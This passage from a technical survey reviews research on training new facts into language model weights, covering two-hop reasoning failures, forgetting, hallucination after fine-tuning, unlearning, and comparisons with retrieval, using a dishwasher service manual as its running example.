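Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) called this failure the two-hop curse in a paper later renamed *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They invented 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", a made-up city. They fine-tuned four models, including an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 and GPT-4o, on many wordings of these facts. For 450 chains, the training set also included two-hop questions with answers, so that the models could learn to combine facts. They then asked the models two-hop questions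 about the other 243 chains. The models knew the individual facts and did well when they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

Llama 3 could answer some two-hop questions immediately when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt. It also had some success when only the first fact was new. For example, it learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, and was then asked who created that person's favourite language. Llama recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the older ones, such as who created Scala. If it had combined them reliably, it would have scored about 65% on the two-hop questions, but it scored about 20%.

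Balesni and colleagues suggest that the cause is how a model learns the bridge. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to output "Hay", but to find Hay's birthplace it needs "Hay" as an input. The internal state that leads it to produce a name may differ from its state after reading that name. Writing out the steps avoids the problem because the model then reads the name it has just written. In their experiments, training the first fact into lower layers than the second did not help, and neither did adding loss terms that pushed the internal state towards the bridge's name.

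Dai and colleagues found the same gap with real facts about drugs, proteins and academic papers, which their models mostly didn't know beforehand. After fine-tuning on both facts in a chain, six models recalled at least 97% of the single facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that combined them.

### Repairing the bridge

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, November 2026) reported a way to remove much of the curse in cases like Hart's, where the new fact is the first step and the model already knows the second. The test facts came from MQuAKE, a collection of deliberately false facts with questions that depend on them. For example, the model learned that gelato comes from Portugal, and then had to name the capital of the country gelato comes from.

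Shi separated these questions from an easier kind that makes up most of the two-hop questions in MQuAKE. In the easier kind, the new fact is the last step, so the answer is the word the model was trained to say, and ordinary fine-tuning gets 81% to 89% right. In the harder kind, the new fact is the first step, and the model has to use it to find a different answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to 213 of the harder questions. The first row shows how the untrained models did on the same chains with the original, true facts.

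| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, true facts | 54 | 51 | 52 | 61 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30 | 30 | 30 | 38 |
| Fine-tuning with extra practice questions | 27 | 34 | 31 | 42 |
| Shi's method | 71 | 62 | 63 | 78 |

Fine-tuning failed on the three smaller models even though they knew most of the facts involved. They recalled the new facts 97% to 100% of the time, and they had known 86% to 91% of the second facts before training. Practice questions written by another language model made little difference. After learning that gelato comes from Portugal, Qwen2.5 still gave Rome as the capital of gelato's country of origin. After learning that the band the Fireballs comes from England, it named "England" as that country's head of state.

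To find the cause, Shi replaced part of the model's calculation while it was answering, a technique called patching. The experiment has three steps, shown here for Hart:

1. The original model reads "This is about Japan", and the software stores its internal state at the word "Japan" in one layer.
2. The fine-tuned model reads the question about the head of state of Hart's country. At the end of the phrase that describes her country, the software replaces the state in that layer with the stored one.
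3. The model continues from there and answers.

On a version of the 213 questions phrased as sentences to complete, inserting the right country raised accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55% for Qwen2.5, 35–45% for Llama 3 and 45–51% for Qwen3. These scores are about what the models achieved with their own facts before fine-tuning. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%, so the gain depended on the country being right. The fine-tuned models could still take the second step of the reasoning, but fine-tuning had left them with the wrong country to start it from.

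In separate tests on untrained models, inserting the right entity worked best in the early-to-middle layers, such as layers 2 to 10 of the 28 in Qwen2.5. It didn't work in late layers, because by then the model has already begun looking up the second fact. Qwen2.5 stops using the bridge at about layer 24. When Shi blocked later words from drawing on it from that layer onwards, 99% of the correct answers stayed correct. Within these layers, ordinary fine-tuning had left the bridge about as far from the new country as it was before training.

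Shi's remedy adds two terms to the fine-tuning loss:

loss = fine-tuning loss + 3 · (L_read + L_keep)

L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here e is the original model's state at the word "Japan" in "This is about Japan", and h is the state of the model in training at the end of a description such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart". Both come from the layer where the model finishes using the bridge. The term is zero when the two states are the same, so training moves the state for the description of Hart's country towards the state for "Japan". L_keep penalises any change in the state for the countries of three other people. Neither term needs two-hop questions for training.

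This raised the score from 30% to between 62% and 71% on the three smaller models, above their scores with facts from pretraining. When Shi replaced the target e with the vector that makes the model say "Japan" and changed nothing else, accuracy was only 22–23%. This fits Balesni and colleagues' suggestion that saying a name and reading it involve different states, and it may explain why their loss terms failed.

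Some of these scores are generous because an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the first ten tokens, in either of two phrasings. Stricter scoring gave the same order, with Shi's method at 45% to 53%, the untrained models at 30% to 37% and fine-tuning at 11% to 21%.

The larger limit is the narrow range of the tests. Most of them put one new fact at a time into its own adapter, in models of 7 to 14 billion weights. Llama 3 still improved from 17% to 49% on Balesni and colleagues' questions about fictional people, where each adapter held 20 facts. But in all these questions the bridge was something the original model had already learned, such as a country, so there was a useful state to copy. A service manual often supplies both facts. Code 31 and the ten-minute wait are new to the model, and it may also lack a useful state for the bridge between them, the dry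 rinse pump of one particular machine.

### Do both facts have to appear in chains during pretraining?

Other researchers have studied chains in which every fact is new, and they attribute failures to something other than how the bridge is stored. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, June 2026) extends Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies by giving each of 100,000 people a friend and an enemy. The researchers trained small models from scratch. The training text included two-hop statements, such as when someone's friend was born, for one group of people, and only single facts for a second group.

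After fine-tuning on questions about part of the first group, the best models correctly answered 76% to 78% of two-hop questions about the rest of that group. They never answered more than 2% correctly for the second group, although most versions recalled at least three quarters of the single facts. Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can chain facts only about people who appeared in chains in its pretraining data.

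Statements that named the friend ("Zinedine's friend Thierry was born in...") didn't help by themselves, but statements that left the friend out raised the score on the first group to 54%, perhaps because the test questions leave the friend out too. Even the best models failed at three hops. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations for particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

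In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 made-up single facts and 273,600 two-hop questions. The model learned all the single facts, but 5% of them never appeared in its two-hop training questions. It eventually answered new two-hop questions well when one of these facts came first in the chain, but failed when one came second, however long the training lasted.

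They trace this to the upper layers. The model had found the bridge correctly by layer 5, but when it learns a single fact, the lower layers look it up and the upper layers only turn the result into a word. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up that fact from a bridge found partway through the calculation. Training them to do this with the set-aside facts, without any two-hop questions, substantially improved the scores. Running the text twice through the same four layers, so that the second pass could use the bridge found in the first, also substantially improved them.

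The table shows where these explanations differ.

| | What goes wrong | What should fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Shi | Fine-tuning stores the bridge as a word to say | Training the bridge to match the state after reading its name |
| Zhang and colleagues | The upper layers can't look up the second fact | Practice for the upper layers, or a second pass |
| Karmim and colleagues | The model never met these people in chains | Chains about them in pretraining |

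The accounts are compatible when only the first fact is new. Shi's second facts were familiar ones, such as Japan's head of state, which appear in pretraining text in many contexts, including chains. Zhang and colleagues' model also handled a new first fact followed by a familiar second one, once it had trained for long enough. The accounts conflict when both facts are new. On Shi's account, a correct bridge would be enough. On Zhang and colleagues', the upper layers would still need practice, and on Karmim and colleagues', neither a correct bridge nor practice would help.

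An experiment on Karmim and colleagues' second group would distinguish between these explanations. Those models have learned when Thierry was born and that he is Zinedine's friend, but their training included no chains involving either man. A researcher could add Shi's loss term, using the model's own state after it processes Thierry's name as the target. If two-hop accuracy then rose well above 2%, exposure to chains in pretraining would not be necessary. If it didn't, the researcher could train only the upper layers on the single facts, as Zhang and colleagues did. The result would support Zhang and colleagues' account if accuracy then rose, and Karmim and colleagues' if it did not.

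Dai and colleagues copied a fine-tuned model's state for the first entity in the question from one layer into another, without adding any new information. With the best choice of layers, this raised a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's score on chains of two newly taught facts from 12% to 50%. Copying a state from an unrelated fact gave 19%. So the model could often use a new second fact when the first one reached the right layers, which is evidence against a strict need for pretraining on chains. But the drugs and proteins were real, so pretraining text may have mentioned some of them together.

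Their training version of this repair nearly doubled accuracy on two smaller Qwen models. In Shi's tests, which used different questions, the same method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, trained only the parts of a model that are active during two-hop questions. In GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million weights, this raised accuracy on two- to four-hop MQuAKE questions to 50%, compared with 24% for an ordinary LoRA adapter. The score combines Shi's two kinds of question, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from using a new fact as a first step.

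### Chains from the prompt and from memory

Putting the facts in the prompt avoids most of these difficulties. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models, with reasoning switched off, on chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database. In one condition, the prompt contained the facts under invented names, among 16 other chains. In the other, the models had to rely on memory, and the test included only chains whose individual facts the model knew.

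With the facts in the prompt, every model correctly answered all the two-hop questions and at least 94% of the three-hop ones. From memory, they correctly answered 37% to 64% at two hops and at most 12% at four. Even with the facts in the prompt, no model got more than 29% right at six hops. When the prompt was a list of connections in a random network, the models named a neighbour of a given point almost every time, but a point two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time.

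The facts in the memory condition came from pretraining, so a company that fine-tunes a model on a manual should expect worse results. In other tests, models combined even pretrained facts poorly. *Omanic* (2026) reports that models directly answered only about 60% of multi-step questions when they could answer every step separately.

Shortcuts can make the results look better than they are. In *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), when an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 knew all the single facts, it answered 59% of MQuAKE's two-hop questions and 41% of its four-hop questions. The four-hop figure is more than three times the best score in ImplicitHop, which removed chains whose entities had a direct link that skipped a step. Liu and colleagues found that on longer chains, the final answer often became readable from the model's internal state before the first bridge did. They think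 the model recalls likely answers early, by association, and then selects one. They didn't see this reversal at two hops, where finding the bridge first is still a fair description. But Shi's repair may not carry over to longer chains.

Larger models have become better at combining what they learned in pretraining. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-hop questions, such as which element has an atomic number equal to someone's age at death, without writing anything first. Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions. Its scores rose to 60% and 34% when each question was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300, which gave it more tokens to process before answering. These scores are less certain than GPT-4's because Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so the test had to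 suppress it by other means.

This skill seems to appear late in training. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu trained models of up to 8 billion weights on as many as a trillion tokens of ordinary text. The test prompt contained three birth years and three statements, each saying that two people were born in the same year, and the models had to find a birth year in two steps. None reliably did better than guessing among the three years. The models in ImplicitHop are mostly much larger, and they solved every two-hop question from the prompt. It remains unclear how well models of that size can use facts added later by fine-tuning. GPT-4o, the largest model in Balesni and colleagues' tests, did no better than the small ones.

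### Writing the steps out

Letting the model write before it answers removes much of the problem, though how much depends on its training. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment, the models did well on chains of two new facts once they wrote out the steps, but their training set had included worked examples of this. Dai and colleagues only asked their models to reason step by step, which raised the 7-billion-weight Qwen model from 12% to 39% on chains and a 1.5-billion-weight version from 8% to 13%. On questions that ask what two things have in common, the larger model fell from 77% to 40%. The company should therefore include worked chains in its training material, along with the combined questions and reversals discussed earlier.

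The form of the facts affects the reasoning that a student learns. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), a teacher with a new fact in its prompt wrote reasoning to train a student. When the fact was a bare statement that contradicted what the teacher knew, the teacher sometimes wrote that it had to go along with the user's claim. The student then treated the fact as specific to one question and often failed to apply it elsewhere. Facts set in a background story worked much better. A service manual rarely contradicts what a model knows, but a correction such as the new 300-hour filter interval contradicts what it learned from the old edition.

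Written reasoning also offsets part of what internalisation saves. For the technician's question, the model might write "Code 31 means a dry rinse pump. After a dry run, the H50 needs ten minutes." That is about 25 tokens and costs almost nothing, but a model that first recalls everything it knows about the machine, or goes through the error codes one by one, may write hundreds. The model generates these tokens one after another while the technician waits, and vendors charge more for them than for prompt tokens.

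Prompt caching makes the costs close. At a tenth to a fortieth of the normal price, a cached 50,000-token manual costs as much as 1,250 to 5,000 ordinary input tokens. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, sending the cached manual costs as much as 250 to 1,000 tokens of reasoning. A model with the manual in its prompt may need to write less, since the models in ImplicitHop combined up to three facts from the prompt without writing out any reasoning. But their prompts held a few dozen short facts, and finding the right two lines in a 125-page manual is harder.

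The string of numbers given to Gemini 3 Pro takes less computation, because it is in the prompt and the model doesn't have to write it. Repeating the question several times worked about as well on other models. Even with the numbers, Gemini got 40% of the two-hop questions wrong.

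## Forgetting, side effects and the difficulty of changing what was learned

Besides asking questions about its manual, the company will want to correct lines, show technicians where an answer came from, keep the wiring chapter from outside contractors, and withdraw a manual when a supplier's licence ends. These changes take effect at the next question if the manual is in the prompt, but they take more work once it is in the weights.

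| Operation | Text in the prompt | Text in shared weights | Text in its own adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a line | Edit the line | Train the new value over the old one | Train a new adapter on the new edition |
| Cite the source | Quote the page | Rely on the model to recall a reference | Name the attached manual, but not the page |
| Restrict access | Leave the chapter out of some users' prompts | Train the model to refuse, or keep a second model | Attach the adapter only for permitted users |
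| Delete | Delete the file | Retrain from a copy of the model that predates the text | Delete the adapter |

### Measuring what a model forgets

The same weights serve many tasks, so a change that improves answers about dishwashers can worsen answers about other subjects. Hou and colleagues describe a trade-off between plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the ability to keep old ones. To measure catastrophic forgetting, researchers give the model the same unrelated tests before and after training and subtract the second score from the first. When a model learns several things in turn, they compare its final score on each with its score just after learning it.

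A model can score lower on a test and still have the ability being tested. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a model in five stages, on subjects such as logic, maths and code. On one reasoning test, the apparent losses came mostly from replies that lacked a line with the word "answer" that named an option, which was all the scoring software read. Hou and colleagues cite research that calls recoverable losses spurious forgetting.

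### Learning new documents without losing skills

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* measured how much training on new documents damages a finished assistant. Its method, DiSC, trains the student, as described earlier, to predict a later part of a document without the text before it. DiSC uses about five sentences from each document and processes them all in one pass through each model. It doesn't require anyone to write questions.

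The researchers trained four models on 5,000 invented news articles that contradicted what the models knew. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The questions on the new facts had four options.

| | New facts | Following instructions | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Fine-tuning, tuned for new facts | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
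| The same with a LoRA adapter | 35.6 | 75.9 | 43.5 | 78.7 |
| Fine-tuning, tuned to limit damage | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| DiSC, tuned to limit damage | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |

For the last two rows, the researchers tried ten learning rates and kept the one that taught the most facts while lowering the score on each of the other three tests by no more than about five points. The small losses in those rows are therefore partly due to this selection. The new-facts column is more informative, since DiSC scored 4 to 11 points higher there than fine-tuning across the four models, under the same limit on losses.

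Fine-tuning mostly damaged skills that the models gained in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The Qwen model scored 27.4% in maths before post-training and 49.9% after, but fine-tuning on the articles lowered its score to 24.5%. Scores barely changed on reasoning tests where post-training had made little difference. Across seven tests, the gain from post-training correlated with the later loss at 0.83 or more for three models and 0.56 for the fourth. Training on raw documents seems to push an assistant back towards being a text predictor, which is a good reason for the company not to train on the bare manual.

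### Merging with the original model

Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inject, Align, Recover*, accept the damage and then repair part of it. In the first stage, the model learns to continue documents, rebuild them from summaries and reproduce them. It then practises answering questions about them. Finally, the researchers merge its weights θ with those of the original model θ₀. The simplest form of merging is

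θ_merged = θ₀ + λ(θ − θ₀)

where λ is between 0 and 1, so the merged model keeps only part of the change. With a LoRA adapter, the company could do the same by turning down the strength setting α.

The table shows the results for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on one of the two document collections. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge with four options per question.

| | Document questions | Following instructions | MMLU |
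|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.3 | 84.8 | 65.8 |
| Fine-tuned on questions and answers | 42.4 | 51.1 | 8.8 |
| All three stages | 50.5 | 59.8 | 19.5 |

Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so lost knowledge alone can't explain the fine-tuned model's lower score. The model probably stopped replying with an option letter, which would hurt its score because the test allowed only ten tokens per answer. This is still a serious fault in an assistant, but it should be easier to repair than lost knowledge.

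Across eight combinations of model and collection, the full three-stage method beat plain fine-tuning by an average of 3.6 points on the document questions and 12.1 points on the general tests. Kou and colleagues also measured the effect of the third stage, merging, separately on Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights. Merging raised the average general score by 14.9 to 24.1 points and lowered the document-question score by about one point. This recovered between 38% and 67% of the general performance lost in the first two stages, so the merged models were still clearly worse general assistants than the originals.

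### Using the earlier model as a teacher

The company can also recover lost behaviour through distillation, using the model from before the training as the teacher. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* tests this on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had learned the company's internal documents. The student replies to ordinary chat prompts unrelated to the documents, and training with reverse KL moves its probabilities towards the earlier model's.

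| | Questions about company documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered most of the remaining loss, and the score on the documents went up. This fits the earlier finding that student-written answers with reverse KL work well for behaviour the student still produces fairly often. The researchers applied distillation only to the model trained on a mixture, so it is unclear whether it could also repair the one that fell to 45%.

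Mixing in chat data helped but did not fully preserve the skill at any proportion. Even fine-tuning a model on its own unaltered replies lowered its score. Thinking Machines suggests that each small batch of replies differs slightly from the model's true probabilities and these errors add up.

Several developers now use the same repair, in which earlier versions of a model teach later ones. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a last training stage in which models saved after the earlier stages teach the final one. In *Pailitao-MMSearch* (2026), a shopping-search model relearns general language skills from its original base model, because the developers can't get the base model's training text to mix into their own training data. Replay also helped when a student learned five subjects in succession. Training it on old prompts to match its own previous version raised its final average score by 3.8 points,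 with the largest gain, 9.4 points, in safety.

### Wrong answers about other things

Researchers had long suspected that teaching a model new facts makes it invent others. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on Google's PaLM 2. They asked the model each question many times, with different examples in the prompt, and called a fact unknown if it never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned it on sets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions. A simple formula described the results well:

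accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and u is the corresponding share for unknown facts. Suppose half the training facts are unknown. The model learns the known half first, and the formula then gives an accuracy of 40.6%. This drops to 36.4% once the model has learned the unknown half as well.

The damage was larger when every training fact was unknown. After five to ten passes through the data, the model still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had always got right before, but after 50 passes it correctly answered only 55.8%.

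Gekhman and colleagues found that they could prevent harm from the unknown facts by stopping training early or leaving them out. Neither helps the dishwasher company, because either way the model doesn't learn the manual.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with newer models and found a way to learn the facts with much less damage. They taught a small Qwen model 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93% and then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown ones. Without unknown facts in the training set, it stayed at about 96%. The repair adds a second term to the loss:

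loss = ordinary loss + D_KL( p_frozen ‖ p_θ )

The extra term penalises the student when its probabilities drift from those of the frozen model, a copy saved after one pass through the known facts. With this term, accuracy on the other facts ended at 91%, and the student learned almost as many new facts as without it. Using LoRA adapters of various sizes or penalising weight changes left that accuracy between 78% and 84%.

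To find the cause, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Learning a million places with realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million with random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. The model learned both sets completely, so neither a lack of storage space nor a general habit of guessing explains the difference.

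Kaplan and colleagues explain it by treating the model as a memory that finds each fact by the internal state its name produces. When two names produce similar states, writing one fact also changes the answer for the other, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes Milan towards Greece. If M new facts have a typical overlap ρ with an old one, the disturbance to the old fact grows roughly as

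ρ · √M

Halving the overlap therefore helps as much as learning a quarter as many facts. An old fact is lost when the disturbance exceeds the model's margin of confidence in it. This explanation predicts the order of the losses but not their exact size. In a test with 10,000 new places of four kinds, the losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, increasing with the overlap measured before training.

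For the dishwasher company, the model's knowledge of other dishwashers is most at risk. "The inlet filter of the H50" resembles descriptions of other machines' inlet filters, so the model could give the new 400-hour figure when asked about a competitor's machine. But a manual holds hundreds or a few thousand facts, and at that scale the losses were a few points. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also cites work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. That can happen without changing the model's top answer, which would make it consistent with the small losses from random identifiers.

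Both experiments used ordinary fine-tuning on bare answers, and context distillation may do less harm. In the DiSC tests, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a harder version of MMLU fell from 42.9% to 38.3% after fine-tuning, but only to 41.3% after DiSC. That benchmark covers broad knowledge, and the DiSC experiments did not test whether the model had started giving wrong answers about topics close to the training material.

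Another fix is to remove facts the model doesn't know from the training answers. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, quizzed a base model on every claim in a set of training answers and cut the claims it couldn't reliably recall. After training on the trimmed answers, 56.2% of the model's claims in short biographies were correct, against 36.0% with the original answers. But the model declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from 4, and made about half as many correct claims in total. The company can't trim the manual this way, since the unknown facts are the ones it wants to teach, but it could trim any general question-and-answer data it mixes in.

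### New editions

If the filter interval drops from 400 to 300 hours and the manual is in shared weights, training has to overcome the old value as well as teach the new one. The invented news articles used to test DiSC are a harsh version of this problem. Before training, the Qwen model chose the right option only 15.5% of the time, worse than guessing, because the options included outdated facts it had learned. After DiSC, the four models scored between 37% and 45%. Even when the researchers tuned only for the new facts and ignored damage elsewhere, Llama reached just 49.5%.

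The old value can also persist in conclusions drawn from it, as in Shi's gelato example. The dishwasher model might output 300 hours but still give technicians in hard-water towns a return interval of 200 hours instead of 150. The company should therefore regenerate all the practice questions from the new edition, including those that draw on more than one page.

With a separate adapter, the company can avoid the conflict by discarding the old adapter and training a new one on the frozen model, which never learned 400. This works because the original model has no information about the H50, but it wouldn't remove something the model learned in pretraining. A technician may also need the old value, for instance to check whether last year's service was on time. The model can compare the two editions if both are in the prompt. To train both into the weights, the company has to name the edition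 in the training questions or keep a separate adapter for each.

### Many updates in a row

A company with frequent changes might merge each small adapter into the weights and train the next one on the result. SEAL's accuracy on earlier passages declined over such a series. Before each merge, *STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) measures how much the new adapter would harm answers about earlier passages. If the harm exceeds a limit, it scales the adapter down until the harm is acceptable, or rejects it if even a tenth of its strength does too much harm.

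One experiment tested three measures of harm on series of eight SQuAD passages, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model: the drop in correct answers, the drop in the model's confidence in its own answers, and the KL divergence from the earlier model. Limiting the drop in correct answers to seven points worked best. It scaled down 41 of 84 updates and rejected none. Average accuracy rose from 33.5% to 38.5%, a total gain of 0.397 over the eight passages. With the strictest KL limit, accuracy was 29.5%, compared with 32.0% before any training.

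Hoy and Celik conclude that the check reduces forgetting, but they report no series without it, so their results can't show this. A gain of five points is also small compared with SEAL's 14-point gain when each passage had its own adapter. Scaling an adapter down weakens the new facts along with the side effects. Testing old knowledge before accepting an update is still a sound idea, and the company could do this with a fixed set of questions about every manual.

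### Deleting and restricting a text

Deleting a manual from a model is hard because training spread it across weights that also store everything else. The company could train the model to refuse questions about the manual or answer them wrongly, but this would change the model's replies without necessarily removing the knowledge. Much of what fine-tuning seems to erase comes back after a short distillation or a merge, and Kaplan and colleagues think that some of the facts their models lost may still be stored but inaccessible. A model's failure to answer is therefore weak evidence that the manual is gone. To be certain, the company has to return to a copy of the model from before it was trained on the manual and repeat all later training without it.

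If the company used a separate adapter, it can delete that one file, which leaves the frozen weights unchanged. It also has to delete the practice questions, paraphrases and teacher answers, which restate the manual. If it merged the adapter into the weights, it can subtract the adapter's matrices, provided it kept them and recorded their scale. But any adapter it trained after the merge was trained on weights that included the deleted one.

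Everyone who can use a model with shared weights can ask about anything those weights have learned, and a model trained to refuse a question may still answer it when a user rewords it. With retrieval, the software can exclude pages the user isn't allowed to see before searching the rest. With adapters, it can check the user's rights before attaching one, but it can only grant or withhold the whole adapter.

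### Answers without a source

When the answer comes from the weights, there is no passage to show the technician. The model can write a reference from memory, but the reference may be wrong too. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to write a paragraph on each of 2,500 scientific topics and list references. They scored the references from 0 to 1 according to how many existed. In every pair, the model fine-tuned on scientific papers scored lower than the general model it came from. For example, a general model with 70 billion weights scored 0.300, and its scientific version scored 0.177. The highest score, 0.451, went to a commercial model that searches the web.

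The scientific models also assigned lower probabilities to their own words but wrote in a slightly more assertive tone. Their factual accuracy was lower on average, though it was higher in some model families. Automatic fact-checkers agreed only modestly with experts. The citation result is more reliable because checking citations only requires looking up titles.

The company has an easier task because its manual is fixed and has page numbers. It can put the page number in every training answer, so that the student learns to write "400 hours (page 40)". The software can then check that page 40 contains the figure. This catches many invented answers, but the company has to keep the manual outside the model. The check also misses incomplete answers with correct citations, such as one that cites page 40 when the technician also needed page 112.

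### What separate adapters restore

Most of these difficulties arguably come from putting everything in the same weights. Using a separate adapter makes deletion exact, keeps old and new editions apart, and leaves the model undamaged when the adapter is detached. But an attached adapter causes many of the same side effects. In the DiSC tests, the LoRA adapter lowered the Qwen model's scores by five points in following instructions and six in maths. Thinking Machines found that a model trained with an adapter learned less from the internal documents than one given full training, and still lost skills. Adapters also didn't prevent the errors about other facts in Kaplan and colleagues' tests.

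Detaching the adapter avoids this only when a question is unrelated to what the adapter learned. A technician who asks for a service schedule as a table, with all intervals halved for hard water, needs the model to recall the manual, do arithmetic and follow instructions in the same reply. For such questions the company still needs a method that does little damage, such as DiSC, or a round of distillation from the original model.

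To hide only the wiring chapter or replace only page 40, the company would need a separate adapter for each chapter. The software would then have to choose among more adapters, and a question about the filter in a hard-water town might need two at once. Combining adapters loses part of what each one holds, as the merging tests showed.

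## Accuracy compared with prompting and retrieval

A company might accept the side effects and the loss of flexibility if a trained model answered more accurately than the same model with retrieval or with the manual in its prompt. Published comparisons range from retrieval beating training by more than 35 points to training coming out ahead. Improvements in training methods explain part of the disagreement, and differences in how researchers set up the comparison explain the rest.

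### What a fair comparison needs

Both methods should start from the same base model, because a stronger model could win whatever the method. The test facts should be new to that model, and the test questions have to stay out of training. Five scores then show what each method contributes:

| Model | Prompt | What the score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Question only | How much the model knows or can guess |
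| Untrained | Question and retrieved passages | What ordinary RAG achieves |
| Untrained | Question and the correct page | What RAG would achieve if the search never failed |
| Trained | Question only | What training put into the weights |
| Trained | Question and retrieved passages | Whether the two methods add up |

Retrieval looks useless or even harmful when it is tested on questions the model can already answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model correctly answered 83.7% of questions about well-known subjects without any documents, about six points more than with retrieved passages. For example, it could name the San Francisco 49ers as Kaepernick's team without documents. With RAG, it was instructed to answer only from the passages, so it replied "Not enough information" when the search didn't find the answer. Given three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer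 all 147 times.

Such questions can make training look better too. Zhong and colleagues illustrate CLIK with a passage about Super Bowl 50, but note that their model already contained much of this information before CLIK training, so they used altered facts to test whether CLIK had added new information to the model.

In *RING*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026) used 170,000 news articles from June and July 2025, published after their Qwen3 models' training data ended. Their method gives the model a second copy of part of each layer and trains the articles into that copy. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to write out the relevant passage from memory before it answers. The table gives the percentage of English questions that the 8-billion-weight model answered correctly.

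| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No documents, no training | 6.8 |
| RAG, weakest search program, one document | 28.6 |
| RAG, best search program, one document | 33.8 |
| RAG, best search program, five documents | 37.2 |
| RAG, ten documents found, a second model picks three | 39.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model | 26.9 |
| RING, no documents | 35.1 |

RING scores 6.5 points higher than the weakest retriever and 4.4 points lower than the strongest, so a comparison with retrieval means little unless it names the retriever. With a 14-billion-parameter model, RING scored higher than the strongest retriever in English (41.2% against 38.3%) but lower in Chinese (37.9% against 39.8%).

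The scoring method can also favour one side. Figuerola Hurtado's adapter scored 85.7%, compared with 62.6% for retrieval by keyword search and 67.5% for the untrained model given the correct passage. A model is unlikely to miss a third of the questions when it has the correct passage. The scoring favoured the adapter, which had learned to write in the style of the reference answers, so he treats the retrieval score as a lower bound.

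The comparison also depends on what the search returns. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on science questions from 45.2% to 75.5%, matching or beating the best retrieval set-up. But the retrieval set-up searched solved practice questions instead of source documents, so the result doesn't show how training compares with ordinary RAG.

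### From raw text to distillation

In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) made one of the first direct comparisons of fine-tuning and RAG, and found RAG much more accurate. They fine-tuned three models with 7 billion weights on the text of Wikipedia articles, then asked 910 four-option questions about US events after the models' training data ended. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

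| | Mistral | Llama 2 | Orca 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.1 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| Untrained, with RAG | 87.5 | 58.5 | 87.6 |
| Trained on the articles | 50.4 | 21.9 | 51.1 |
| Trained on ten paraphrases of each passage | 58.8 | 39.2 | 56.6 |
| The same, with RAG | 83.0 | 52.0 | 82.6 |

Guessing would score 25%, so the untrained models could partly work out the answers. The test also suited retrieval, because GPT-4 wrote each question from a single passage in the collection. Accuracy rose with each added paraphrase, but RAG stayed far ahead. RAG also worked better with the untrained models than with the trained ones.

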